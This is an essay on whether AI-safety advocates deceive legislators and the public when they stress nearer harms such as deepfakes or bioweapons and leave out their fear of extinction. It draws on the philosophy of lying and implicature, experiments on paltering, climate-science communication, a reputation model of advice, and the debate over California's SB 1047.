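Softened warnings are often about real problems. Most of the academics Hobbhahn met thought intentional harm from AI, such as a government using it for surveillance, was a bigger problem than unintended side effects. A commenter, ZY, agreed with most of his findings but added that faked pornography of real people and AI-generated images of child abuse already exist. ZY also said that people working on these problems can't easily drop them for existential risk. A speaker who talks about these harms gives the listener a reason for concern that would still be good if the speaker were completely wrong about extinction.

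Speakers can also choose which AI risks to emphasise based on their audience. A commenter under the EA Forum copy of *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, who had discussed AI safety with 30 to 50 academic faculty over six years, reported that those on the left often seemed to respond more to algorithmic bias and unemployment, and libertarians to censorship and military misuse. Conservatives were often surprisingly open to arguments about existential risk, which the commenter linked to their view of civilisation as fragile. Tailoring the message to the audience therefore sometimes means starting with existential risk.

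Amodei has made a version of this argument about policy. In a passage that Bensinger quotes, he told lawmakers that long-term risks are hard to approach because they are abstract and distant, and that it may be best to address more imminent risks "that serve as practice for them." He at least told them that he had larger risks in mind. Bensinger objected that someone who expects powerful AI as soon as Amodei does can't justify calling its dangers "distant". Even if the practice argument is sound, that word would mislead a senator about how much time there is to practise.

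Soares had a different worry about shared ground, which was that people in Washington had picked issues they expected to "fly". When told that many there really do care about AI-enabled bioweapons, he asked whether they would still put bioweapons first if the whole world already agreed that the race to superintelligence was suicidal. He bet that they wouldn't. He was guessing about other people's motives, but speakers can ask themselves the same question.

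Listeners who have their own reasons to care about AI safety may also carry on as before. Hobbhahn found that researchers were often more eager to present their existing topic as safety work than to change it, and admitted that he had once done this himself.

In the discussion under Soares's post, someone who spent about a year at PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, reported a similar disappointment. They had expected people who joined for other reasons to start caring about extinction risk, as people who become vegan for the environment often start caring about animals. They persuaded the organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI to share PauseAI's material, but saw no effect. This is one campaigner's experience, and the artists may not have liked the material.

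The campaigner kept using topical issues. PauseAI later held a protest accusing Google DeepMind of breaking commitments from an AI summit in Seoul, and extinction featured in the signs, the speeches and a comic sketch. Campaigners can use a current grievance this way and still tell everyone what they mainly fear. Appealing to shared concerns is harder to defend when listeners never learn that the campaigners have others.

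### When the speaker isn't sure

Soares suspected that some people undersell the danger because they are preoccupied with their movement's internal dispute over whether the risk is about 25% or more than 90%. When an elected official asks how bad things look, he thought, they sound unsure about the number and forget that they are quite confident the AI race is reckless. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was sceptical. He didn't know anyone who spoke to officials without confidence for that reason.

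The participant with the 25% estimate had a better reason for caution. They wouldn't simply call for a stop, because the wrong kind of stop could do harm.

How likely someone thinks an AI disaster is can change which policies they should support. Suppose, with invented figures, that a badly designed halt would remove the danger from AI but had a 30% chance of causing an equally bad disaster of another kind. Someone who put the danger from AI at 90% should accept that halt, while someone who put it at 25% should refuse it and ask for a better one.

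He compared the call to stop with leftists in Iran arguing that the Shah's regime was ridiculous and should stop. In some sense they were correct, but so much depended on how it stopped that he didn't think they should have argued it so confidently. (The revolution of 1979 brought clerics to power, and they went on to crush the left.)

He admitted that he had sometimes left out his wish for AI development to stop, and said he was now trying to say more consistently that "obviously I wish people just wouldn't do this". He still refused to call the situation unacceptable by normal standards of risk management. He thought no normal standard existed for decisions about the future of humanity, just as none existed for Britain or the United States when deciding whether to join the Second World War.

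This is probably the most useful concession in the debate, because it separates a wish from a demand. He can't predict the effects of a halt, which is a good reason not to demand one. But that uncertainty doesn't justify leaving out the wish, since he is confident of it and can state it in a few words.

A commenter discussing *You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window*, a post on the EA Forum, thought that charges of untruthfulness are essentially disagreements about AI itself, so whether people accept a speaker's conduct depends on whether they share the speaker's opinions. The exchange about the 25% estimate suggests otherwise. The man agreed that he had been leaving out something important, even though he had not changed his mind about the risk or about the dangers of a bad halt.

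The distinction came up again in a later argument about Anthropic. Someone called Scott had defended the company and its allies by saying they hadn't called the situation hopeless because "they genuinely believe something different". Bensinger replied that he had never asked them to, and that Anthropic could think it had a chance of solving alignment and still give the public far too calm an impression. He wanted to judge the company by its average statement, weighted by how visible it tries to make each one, rather than by its scariest quotation. That seems a fair way to judge a company that publishes a great deal, though nobody in the exchange worked out the average.

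Critics can also misjudge moderate speakers. Bensinger, a communications specialist at MIRI, published a conversation in which Shlegeris told him he had misread a book reviewer as not too worried about AI. The reviewer had called the risk of misaligned AI takeover "enormously important". As Shlegeris understood it, the reviewer put the chance of a takeover at perhaps 5% and thought that was much too high a risk. Defenders can take this as evidence that critics mistake disagreement for a lack of candour. But if Bensinger missed the reviewer's worry, a busy legislator could easily miss it as well.

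### What nobody asked

One commenter agreed with Soares that people should voice their concerns without shame once they have decided to share them, but was not convinced that they should always share them.

In ordinary life, people can plainly fit what they say to their audience without being dishonest. An engineer at a school meeting about laptops doesn't owe the other parents her opinion on human extinction. Even Alfour makes an exception for private life, such as whether a famous person is gay (*On lies and liars*).

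Alfour also repeats an argument from a critic who planned to keep withholding his most relevant opinions from the public. Witnesses swear to tell the whole truth as well as nothing but the truth, and the critic reasoned that the oath wouldn't need to mention the whole truth if leaving things out already counted as lying. Alfour called this the worst reply he had received, but it is a decent point about what the word "lie" means.

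It gives less support to the critic's own conduct. Courts presumably ask witnesses for the whole truth because other people are about to make serious decisions based on the testimony. An expert who briefs legislators on the dangers of AI is much more like the witness than the engineer.

Soares was worried about people who talk to lawmakers only about dangers such as AI-enabled bioweapons "while avoiding saying a word about superintelligence or loss-of-control". These people have already decided to share their concerns and are choosing which ones to mention. The right to stay silent covers someone who doesn't discuss AI at all, or who says openly that they won't discuss parts of the subject, but it is much harder to apply to someone who has agreed to explain the dangers of AI and leaves out the one they fear most.

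### One pitch for every listener

Shlegeris had a more general objection to Soares's advice. He could only understand it as a rule that in politics you should always describe an issue as it looks to you, regardless of the Overton window or what would persuade your listener. He thought the strong version of that rule was "obviously false". He allowed that the advice might be good for Soares, whose personality it suited, and perhaps for many or most of the people they both knew.

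His test case was SB 1047, the California bill on AI safety reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Shlegeris thought a more restrictive bill would have been easier to attack and less likely to pass. He couldn't see who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it if it had been stronger. The AI companies and investors who lobbied against it surely would not have.

Soares answered that he had wanted a bill that openly addressed the threat of extinction and was designed to deal with it, not the same bill with a few more restrictions. He recalled saying at the time that such a bill would be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he warned that this memory could be hindsight bias. He thought the actual bill implied that annual safety reports could deal with the problem fairly well, and that nobody could talk about AI killing everyone and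 be taken seriously.

That answer is a substantial concession. If Soares remembers correctly, he accepted that candour could lose votes on a particular bill, and he was willing to risk that for the sake of candour's effect on later debate. A legislator's aide with one bill to pass this year could reasonably make the opposite choice. In the end, Shlegeris agreed with many of Soares's particular points, but he still thought that SB 1047 as written would have helped reduce the risk of an AI takeover.

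## When leaving something out becomes deception

Hardly anyone in this dispute defends outright lies to officials or the public. The tactical speakers whom Leahy and Alfour described had ruled them out, and people who open with robustness or bioterrorism can usually point out that everything they said was true. The disagreement is about what they left out. Philosophers, psychologists and climate scientists have all worked on the problem of deception by omission, mostly without AI in mind.

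### Lying and deceiving

No definition of lying is universally accepted. The most widely accepted one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), has four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The statement doesn't have to be false, and a researcher who sincerely tells a minister that AI could never kill everyone isn't lying, even if the claim turns out to be wrong.

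On this definition, most softened messages are not lies, because lying requires making a statement the speaker doesn't believe. Leaving out extinction is therefore not a lie, and neither is a true warning about hospital software, whatever the speaker hopes listeners will conclude from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Mary, whose boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but Mary went on a date with him last night. Her answer is a palter, a true statement that creates a false impression.

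In some settings silence counts as a statement. In a 1987 California case, a prospective juror named Eric Luis Meza neither spoke nor raised his hand in response to questions. The court took his silence as a negative answer and found him guilty of perjury. An adviser who says nothing when a minister asks whether there is anything worse to worry about is in a similar position, even though advisers and ministers have no convention that silence means no.

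Some scholars use wider definitions of lying. A few count withholding information as lying if the aim is to deceive, and others think a speaker lies by making a true statement that implies something the speaker believes is false. Alfour also broadens the term with his "anti-information", but most of these other definitions require an intention to deceive, and his doesn't.

Philosophers commonly define deceiving as intentionally causing someone, by lying or any other means, to hold a belief that the deceiver thinks is false. A lie that nobody believes is still a lie, but it is only an attempt to deceive. Joseph Ellin, a philosopher quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, counted misleading true statements as deception, along with deliberately withholding information when this leads someone to a false conclusion. He thought that people can deceive inadvertently, but that a deliberate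 deceiver must want the other person to reach the false conclusion.

Philosophers also disagree, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about whether deception has to aim at creating a false belief or can consist of keeping someone from a true one. A softened briefing can give a minister the false belief that the experts aren't worried about extinction, or it can leave a minister who had never thought about extinction still unaware of it. The charge of deception fits the first case much better.

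### What silence implies

The philosopher Paul Grice explained how an omission can lead a listener to form a belief. He proposed that people in conversation assume they are cooperating. They expect one another to give as much information as the purpose of the conversation requires, to say only what they believe and have evidence for, to stay relevant and to be clear. When a remark seems to fall short, the listener looks for an explanation consistent with cooperation. An implicature is what the listener infers in this way, beyond the literal meaning of the words.

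Grice's best-known example is a tutor's reference for a student who has applied for a philosophy job. The tutor writes only that the student's English is excellent and his attendance regular. The reader knows that the tutor must have an opinion of the student's philosophy, and that the tutor knows the reader wants to hear it. So the reader naturally concludes that the student is no good at philosophy, though the tutor never said so.

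Suppose a parliamentary committee asks an AI expert to name the main dangers of AI, and she lists unreliable software, bias and deepfakes. Like the reader of the reference, the members infer that she probably doesn't believe there is a much greater danger, because they asked for the main ones, she would know of any such danger, and she seems to be trying to help. If they had asked only about deepfakes, they could have inferred nothing from her silence about extinction.

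Speakers can also cancel an implicature without contradicting themselves. The expert could add, "These aren't the dangers that worry me most." That takes a few seconds, so lack of time is a poor excuse for not correcting the false impression.

The philosopher Jennifer Saul argued in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) that misleading someone is generally no better than lying to them, though many people feel that it is. In one of her examples, George wants to kill Frieda, who has a severe peanut allergy, and cooks her dinner in peanut oil. When Frieda asks whether he put any peanuts in the meal, he truthfully says no. It would be strange to give George credit for avoiding a lie. In a gentler example, a dying woman asks a visitor how her son is. The visitor saw him yesterday, happy and healthy, but knows that a truck killed him soon afterwards. Saul thinks that if deceiving the woman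 is acceptable, saying "I saw him yesterday and he was happy and healthy" is no better than telling her a plain lie.

Saul allowed for exceptions in special settings such as courtrooms, where a lawyer's job is to press an evasive witness. She also thought we can learn something about a person's character from their choice to mislead rather than lie, since they may be trying to act well.

A defender might reply that the listener draws the inference and so shares the responsibility. This has some force when the listener is a lawyer who knows which follow-up questions to ask, but much less when the listener is a legislator hearing about AI for the first time. Even a listener's carelessness doesn't make the speaker less responsible, just as an open window doesn't make a burglar less guilty.

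If Saul's argument is right, a speaker can't defend a misleading message by pointing out that it contained nothing false. The argument doesn't show that every softened message misleads, or that misleading is always wrong. If lying would be justified to prevent a catastrophe, misleading would be too, but the speaker would have to give the same kind of justification as a liar.

### How it looks to each side

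People who palter, or mislead others with true statements, tend to judge it more kindly than the people they mislead. In one of the negotiation studies in *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017), 258 people imagined buying or selling a used car that had recently needed a mechanic twice because it would not start. When the buyer asked about engine problems, the seller answered truthfully that the car drove smoothly and had started without trouble in freezing weather the week before. Participants in the seller's role rated their own honesty and trustworthiness at 3.42 on a seven-point scale, while those in the buyer's role rated the seller at 2.49.

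The instructions may have widened that gap. Buyers read that the seller had knowingly withheld the relevant facts while creating the opposite impression. Sellers read only that the buyer had left without learning about the car's mechanical problems.

Rogers and colleagues also had 98 pairs of people negotiate over a property by online chat. The buyers knew that a change in zoning law would soon make the land much more valuable. The researchers told some buyers to answer honestly about their plans and others to palter, for example by remarking that they had only ever done residential development. When the sellers learned the truth, they rated the honesty of buyers in the paltering group at 2.8 out of 7, while those buyers had rated themselves at 5.0.

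But buyers in the honest group also rated themselves more favorably than the sellers rated them, 6.1 to 4.6, though the comparison is complicated because some of these buyers had paltered despite their instructions. The gap between buyers' and sellers' ratings differed by about 0.7 points between the two groups, which fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Buyers' apparent blindness to their own paltering may therefore be partly ordinary self-flattery.

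There is stronger evidence that people dislike a palter once they discover it. In a face-to-face experiment, 80 students played sellers of a property, and trained assistants played buyers. Each seller asked whether the buyer planned a commercial development, which would make the land worth more. The assistants told the truth, lied, or paltered by talking about their past experience with residential property.

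| Buyer's answer | Average lowest price the seller would accept | Seller's rating of the buyer's honesty after learning the truth (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Palter | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

The palter and the lie did not differ significantly on either measure. Before learning the truth, the sellers trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally.

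Speakers nevertheless strongly prefer paltering (misleading people with true statements) to lying. Rogers and colleagues asked 550 people to imagine selling a faulty car, with a dollar bonus if it sold. An honest answer gave a 30% chance of a sale. Some participants could lie instead, which raised the chance to 80%, and 55% of them did. Others could palter, which raised it to only 60%, yet 71% of them did.

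Whether the buyer asked also seems to matter. Another 255 people imagined selling a car and giving a misleading answer about its engine, after the buyer had asked either about the engine or only about dents. They rated their own conduct worse when the buyer had asked about the engine (2.74) than when the buyer had not (3.41). The paper's abstract attributes these judgments to the people misled, but the raters were playing the seller, so the result doesn't show whether listeners draw the same distinction.

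The paper also reports a survey of 184 executives, in which 52% said they paltered in at least some of their negotiations and 21% said they told outright lies. This survey deserves less weight than the experiments. Other researchers have accused one of the paper's co-authors, Francesca Gino, of falsifying data in other work, which she denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a record of who collected the paper's data, three of her four co-authors reported that she took part in data collection only for the executive survey, and the fourth did not know.

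All of these studies involved a buyer and a seller with opposed interests. A researcher who softens a warning about AI usually thinks this helps the listener, so a listener who found out might be more forgiving, or might be angrier because people expect more candour from a scientist than from someone selling a car. The experiments don't show which is more likely, but they do suggest that feeling honest is poor evidence of how a message will look to someone who later learns what the speaker left out.

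### Effective or honest

Climate scientists faced a version of this choice decades earlier. In 1989 *Discover* published remarks by the climate scientist Stephen Schneider about talking to the media. He said that he and his colleagues had promised, as scientists, to tell the whole truth, with all the doubts and caveats, but that as human beings they also wanted to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change, which required public support and therefore media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios", he said, and make little mention of any doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could resolve. He said each scientist had to find the right balance "between being effective and being honest", and added, "I hope that means being both."

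Critics often quoted the passage without its last sentence. In 1996 the economist Julian Simon, writing in the American Physical Society's newspaper, *APS News*, also claimed that Schneider had advised scientists to consider "stretching the truth", which Schneider had never said. Simon told the editor about the mistake after the issue had gone to print. Schneider replied in the same newspaper that even the corrected quotation misrepresented him. He said he had been complaining about a soundbite culture that gives nobody time to explain both the dangers and the caveats, and that he rejected the idea that the end justifies the means.

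The full quotation mostly supports him, since he plainly hoped that scientists could be both honest and effective. His critics quoted him unfairly, but their criticism had some basis, because he did say "we have to", and a balance between honesty and effectiveness suggests that a speaker may give up some of one for the other.

Schneider offered two remedies. Scientists could use metaphors that briefly convey both urgency and uncertainty, and they could write at several lengths, from editorials to books, so that interested readers could find their fuller views of the risks and doubts. He also urged scientists to tell audiences that science can address what might happen and how likely it is, but that deciding what to do depends on values.

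He described the temptation to sound more certain than the evidence allowed, while a softened AI warning makes the speaker sound less alarmed than they are. His remedies could help with either problem. A researcher with two minutes on the radio could talk about fraud and keep a page under her own name where she says that she mainly fears extinction. But the page helps only people who know to look for it, and Christiano's statement about a pause had the same problem.

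The philosopher Stephen John took a much more permissive view in his 2018 paper *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*. Using climate science as his case, he argued that scientists have no basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. Most people cannot check a climate model, so they rely on scientific institutions. John argued that showing them how those institutions work may confuse them and turn them away from true conclusions.

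The worry about trust may have some merit. According to *Lying increases trust in science*, openness raises public trust when the news is good and lowers it when the news is bad. The paper's remedy, however, is to teach people that science is fallible, so that bad news no longer shocks them.

In a reply to John, Moore (2018) recalled a 1961 survey in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* suggesting that 90% of doctors who diagnosed cancer would choose not to tell the patient. Some feared that patients might kill themselves, though they had no good evidence for this, and some felt that treatment was futile. Moore took the survey as a reminder that experts often distrust lay people. The doctors' silence is an uncomfortable precedent for an AI researcher who has decided that legislators can't cope with hearing about extinction.

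Other philosophers have rejected the permissive view too. Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, argued that it looks weak given how journalists pass science on to the public. Joshua Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, classed it as epistemic paternalism, in which experts manage what the public knows for the public's own good.

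Even if John is right, his argument gives little support to softened messaging. It might allow scientists to hide the untidy process behind a finding so that the public will believe it, but a softened AI warning hides the speaker's main conclusion. Climate science also has large institutions that report broad agreement, and people can rely on them without knowing what any one scientist thinks. Experts disagree sharply about extinction from AI, so the public depends more on what individual researchers say and has more to lose when those researchers hold back.

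### Four questions

Taken together, these arguments suggest four questions to ask about any message that leaves out extinction:

1. What was the listener trying to learn?
2. What would the listener infer from the speaker's silence?
3. Did the speaker intend that inference, or at least foresee it?
4. Would the speaker have answered a direct question truthfully?

If the listener wasn't trying to learn about the speaker's fears, and would infer nothing from silence, the omission deceives nobody. If the listener would infer something false, it matters what the speaker intended and foresaw. A speaker who wants a minister to think experts aren't worried about extinction, and succeeds, has deceived the minister on the usual definition. A speaker who foresees the mistake but doesn't want it has misled the minister by omission. Ellin would not call that deliberate deception, though Alfour would call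 it a lie. A speaker who didn't foresee the inference has made an honest mistake and ought to correct it.

A useful way to check a speaker's motives is to imagine asking them directly. A speaker who would readily say "Yes, extinction is what worries me most" is probably just being reticent, while one who would change the subject is protecting the false impression. But being willing to answer isn't enough when the listener doesn't know what to ask. Rogers and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people sold a computer with a faulty hard drive, and buyers who asked no direct questions never found out about the fault.

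These questions are for deciding whether a message deceives. Whether a particular deception could be justified is a separate matter.

Suppose a researcher who fears extinction from AI publishes a method that makes image classifiers more reliable in fog, and her paper doesn't mention that fear. This isn't deceptive. Readers want to know whether the method works, and they can check the experiments without knowing why she ran them. They also won't conclude from her silence that she thinks AI is safe. It would be deceptive if she wrote that concern about self-driving cars had motivated the work when it hadn't. A funder who asks what she hopes the research will eventually achieve deserves a fuller answer than a reader of the paper.

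In a recruitment talk, a researcher tells students about biased hiring software and says, "This is why I work on this." If bias played no part in the decision, the sentence is a lie in the narrow sense. If bias was a real but secondary reason, the sentence may be literally defensible, but students will think bias was the main reason. They want to know the main reason because they are deciding whether to follow the speaker into the field. The speaker can easily foresee the mistake and could prevent it by saying that bias is one reason but extinction is the bigger one.

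Hobbhahn's pitch is different, because he starts with technical problems without claiming that they are his main reason for working on safety.

Suppose an organisation whose staff mainly fear extinction sends a legislator a four-page policy brief on AI. If the brief is titled "The main risks of advanced AI", the legislator will reasonably assume that it includes whatever worries the staff most, so leaving out extinction is misleading. Experienced policy staff can hardly claim that they didn't foresee this. Leaving extinction out of a brief titled "Screening AI models for help with pathogens" implies little, because the legislator is reading it to learn about pathogens.

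Omissions are harder to judge in an organisation's report, because staff disagree and the report may have a narrow official purpose. In the 2026 discussion under his post *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community*, Alfour applied his standard to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. He wrote that if its people primarily care about extinction, it is bad that its trend report doesn't mention the subject. But someone who opens a report on measured trends may only want the measurements, and civil servants don't usually publish their private fears. Neither point excuses the omission when an independent group says its brief sets out the most important risks. The group could mostly fix the problem by adding a sentence on what its staff fear most and where to read more.

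The hardest case is a public campaign about a real problem that isn't the campaigners' main concern. If the campaign is about deepfakes, readers probably want to know how common they are, how much harm they do and what the law should say. Many won't care what else the campaigners worry about. Lawmakers have more reason to care, because a group that mainly wants to slow AI down might favour broader rules than deepfakes alone would justify.

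### The deepfakes campaign

ControlAI's campaign against deepfakes was of this kind. Alfour has said that the group started with short campaigns "to get things going funding-wise", including ones on the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, the EU's AI Act and deepfakes. He says it talked about extinction risks in this period, but also about many other things.

The argument over the deepfakes campaign began when a critic of Alfour's 2026 post said that focusing on current issues often leads people into dishonest scaremongering. The critic added that they were glad ControlAI had stopped doing this with deepfakes. Alfour denied it, which prompted Oliver Habryka to accuse the campaign of exaggerating the harm. He also complained that the campaign page offered "vibes" instead of arguments.

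Habryka guessed that Alfour had acted in bad faith, because he would be surprised if Alfour really thought deepfakes were so bad. In case Alfour did, Habryka offered to persuade him that substantially regulating AI just to address deepfakes would do more harm than good.

Alfour answered by quoting the page, which warned that people use deepfakes for sexual abuse, fraud and harassment, and that anyone can make one from a single photo or a ten-second voice clip. He said these were arguments worded for the public, and that the campaign had a longer report for people who wanted more. He pointed out that most people find pornography made without the subject's consent morally abhorrent. He also said he would still like to hear Habryka's case against regulation, which Habryka had never sent him.

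Habryka and Alfour were arguing about two accusations. The first was that the page exaggerated about deepfakes, which someone could settle by checking the statistics, though neither of them did so in the exchange. The second was that the campaign hid its purpose. That depends on what ControlAI's staff wanted at the time, and Habryka presented his view of that as a guess. Alfour's reply mostly defended the page's content and did not say how much the wish to slow AI had motivated the campaign.

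Judged by the four questions, the campaign seems fairly harmless to someone who only wanted to know about deepfakes, provided its facts were right. It seems worse for a lawmaker who was deciding how broadly to regulate and thought deepfakes were ControlAI's main concern. A truthful answer to "Is this what worries you most?" would have corrected that impression, but few people would have thought to ask.

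Alfour had himself listed the deepfakes campaign among the things ControlAI did before it broke away from the movement's habit of avoiding the subject of extinction. He considered it a strategic mistake but denied that it was dishonest, arguing that deepfakes do real harm and that the campaign described the harm fairly. People who lead with bioterrorism defend themselves against his criticism in the same way.

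## Whether softening wastes credibility or protects it

An advocate who meets a legislator this year will usually want another meeting next year. Both sides of the dispute predict how that second meeting will go.

Critics of softened messaging think many listeners sense in the first meeting that the stated reason doesn't explain the speaker's urgency, because few people are that frightened of deepfakes. They also expect a later switch to warning about extinction to look like a trick. In the discussion under *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares wrote that warning members of Congress only about bioweapons "spends down future credibility", and that a member may be exasperated when the same person returns a year later to say that everyone is on track to die.

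Defenders of softening expect that an advocate who opens with extinction won't get a second meeting. Hobbhahn found that academics took him less seriously when he began that way, and a busy official has even less reason to be patient with someone who sounds like a crank. Defenders think advocates should first be right and useful about something the listener can check, then use the trust this earns to warn about extinction.

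### A late disclosure

Some invented figures show when each prediction is likely to hold. Suppose a legislator thinks 30 of every 100 advocates are strategic, meaning they say whatever they expect to work, and the other 70 are straightforward. One advocate has talked to her several times about biased software. Now he tells her for the first time that his real worry is that AI will kill everyone.

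She might think a strategic advocate has an 80% chance of holding the fear back until he has her attention. A straightforward advocate would probably have mentioned it earlier, so she gives him a 10% chance of disclosing it this late. If 30 of every 100 advocates are strategic, then 24 of those 30 and 7 of the other 70 would disclose it this late. The probability she assigns to this advocate being strategic therefore rises from 30% to 24/31, or about 77%.

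But honest people may often change their minds about AI. If she thinks 35 of the 70 straightforward advocates would make the same disclosure, her suspicion rises only to 24/59, or about 41%.

When an advocate moves from mild warnings to warnings of extinction, the damage to his credibility depends on whether listeners think he believed the stronger claim all along. His public statements are the same either way. Hinton and Bengio said in 2023 that their views had changed, which is the explanation that does the least damage. An advocate whose old blog posts show that he already feared extinction ten years ago can't say this without lying in the narrow sense of stating something he knows is false.

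Similar arithmetic applies to the fear of looking like a crank. Suppose the legislator thinks that 20 of every 100 people who want to talk to her about technology are cranks, and that 18 of those 20 would open with extinction. If only 8 of the 80 sensible people would open that way, someone who does has a 69% chance of being a crank. If 40 of them would, the chance is 31%. Candour does less damage to each speaker's credibility when other respectable people are candid too. Defenders of softening may have been right about the damage in 2014, when hardly anyone respectable warned of extinction, but they could be wrong about it now.

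### An adviser who shares the listener's aims

In *Political Correctness* (2001), the economist Stephen Morris showed how concern for reputation can spoil advice even when the adviser is selfless. He imagines a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a bad way to fight racism. If she says so, the policymaker she advises will think it more likely that she is racist, and will discount her advice on other subjects. She wants her advice on those subjects to keep helping him, so she may recommend affirmative action against her own judgement.

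In the formal model, an adviser and a decision maker play the same game twice:

1. The world is in state 0 or state 1, with equal probability. The adviser receives a private signal that is right with probability γ, which is more than a half but less than one.
2. The adviser is "good" with probability λ, which means she wants exactly what the decision maker wants. Otherwise she is "bad", and wants him to choose as high an action as possible whatever the facts are.
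3. She announces 0 or 1. He then chooses an action equal to the probability he now gives to state 1.
4. The true state becomes public. He revises his opinion of her, and they play again with a new question.

In the last round, the adviser has no reputation left to protect, so a good adviser reports her signal truthfully and a bad one always says 1. In the first round, a bad adviser still says 1 more often than a good one, so saying 1 slightly damages any adviser's reputation, even if she turns out to be right.

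Suppose good advisers truthfully report a signal of 0 or 1, while bad advisers always say 1. If an adviser says 1 and is right, the decision maker's new estimate of the probability that she is good is λγ / (λγ + 1 − λ), where λ is his earlier estimate and γ is the probability that an adviser's signal is right. If λ is 70% and γ is 75%, his estimate falls to 64% when she says 1 and is right, and to 37% when she says 1 and is wrong. If she says 0, it rises to 100% whether she is right or wrong, because only good advisers ever say 0.

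If the adviser cares enough about the second round, the decision maker learns nothing from what she says in the first, either about the question or about her. This happens because good advisers start to avoid saying 1, which makes saying it more damning. The decision maker also stops believing it, so bad advisers gain less from saying it.

In the AI case, 1 stands for "AI could kill everyone", and the bad adviser is someone who would say so regardless of the evidence, perhaps because they dislike technology or want rules that shut out competitors. The model then supports defenders of softening on an important point. An adviser who is neither a coward nor a careerist can still have a real reason to hold back, because she wants people to listen to her later.

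Morris's work also supports the critics of softening, because the listener loses information he would have wanted and each cautious adviser makes it riskier for the next one to speak. Morris also found that advice is sure to become worthless only when the present decision matters little compared with later ones. Someone who thinks decisions in the next few years will determine whether humanity survives therefore has less reason to protect their credibility. They might still protect it if they expect a more important decision soon, such as whether to shut down a particular dangerous system.

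Morris concluded that listeners can still gain from judging advisers by what they say, because it makes biased advisers tone down their advice and helps listeners learn whom to trust. These benefits can outweigh the loss of some honest advice. He also set aside a harmless kind of political correctness, in which speakers change their words but everyone can still work out what they mean. An experienced AI policy adviser may hear "loss of control" and think of extinction, but a newly elected member probably won't.

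The model covers only some of the situations in this dispute. Its adviser fears looking biased, whereas Hobbhahn's listeners suspected him of being foolish or seeking attention. Morris cites earlier work by Scharfstein and Stein, in which managers who want to look clever say what others expect to hear. An adviser who values telling the truth for its own sake is also more likely to stand out from the biased ones, which partly supports Alfour's insistence on honesty as a principle. But bluntness doesn't prove sincerity, since *Careerist experts and political incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2015) showed that unbiased experts may sometimes take provocative positions to improve their reputations.

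Morris's model also assumes that speaking itself requires no sacrifice, and he notes that very different conclusions follow when signals do require one. Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety, gave away about $20 million of equity in an AI company after opponents of a bill he supported called his stake a conflict of interest, according to *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Such a sacrifice may impress even a legislator who distrusts everything an advocate says.

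### California's SB 1047

Both sides now use the bill Hendrycks supported as their standard example. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in 2024. Its sponsors were the youth group Encode Justice, the progressive non-profit Economic Security Project Action, and the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the one-sentence statement on extinction the year before.

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train, and to some expensive modified versions of them. It required developers to:

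- protect the model against theft and misuse, and be able to shut it down fully, before training began;
- write a safety protocol that included tests for dangerous abilities, publish a redacted copy and review it every year;
- withhold the model from the public if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm";
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents to the state attorney general.

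The attorney general could sue developers who broke the rules, and the bill protected employees who reported violations. "Critical harm" covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also covered comparable harm from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

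The bill was stronger than Soares suggests when he says it more or less required annual safety reports. But he is right that it hardly hinted at extinction. Its legislative findings mention "novel threats to public safety and security" and name weapons. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for a hearing on 2 April 2024, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), already described the bill's purpose as preventing "critical harms", so such wording wasn't a last-minute concession.

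Both houses passed the bill in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and that this could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller ones became just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied whether or not a system was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

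One of the drafters, a friend of Soares, took the veto as proof that Soares had been wrong to want a bill that openly addressed extinction. The friend thought the bill was slightly too controversial and might have become law if the drafters had watered it down a little more.

Soares thought politicians had misunderstood what the bill was for. He pointed to Senator Ted Cruz, who said regulation would put the United States behind China, and to J.D. Vance, who said it would entrench the existing technology companies. Both treated AI as an ordinary new industry. Soares blamed the mismatch between fearing extinction and asking for annual reports, which he thought made the bill seem "fishy". He also suspected the bill had turned Cruz and Vance against AI regulation and hardened Newsom and Nancy Pelosi's opposition to doing much.

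At least one opponent did treat the bill as ordinary product regulation. *Blenders Versus Bombs*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compared AI models to electric motors and argued that lawmakers should regulate blenders and bombs rather than the motors inside them. This fits Soares's reading, but someone who doesn't believe that AI could kill everyone would probably have made the same argument even if the bill had mentioned extinction repeatedly.

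Shlegeris replied that a stricter bill would have lost support and gained none. This is persuasive about the votes, and Soares claimed no strong view on whether his version would have been more likely to pass. Soares's claim that his version would have been better for later debate is harder to test, because nobody knows what Cruz and Vance would have said about a bill that called AI a threat to human survival.

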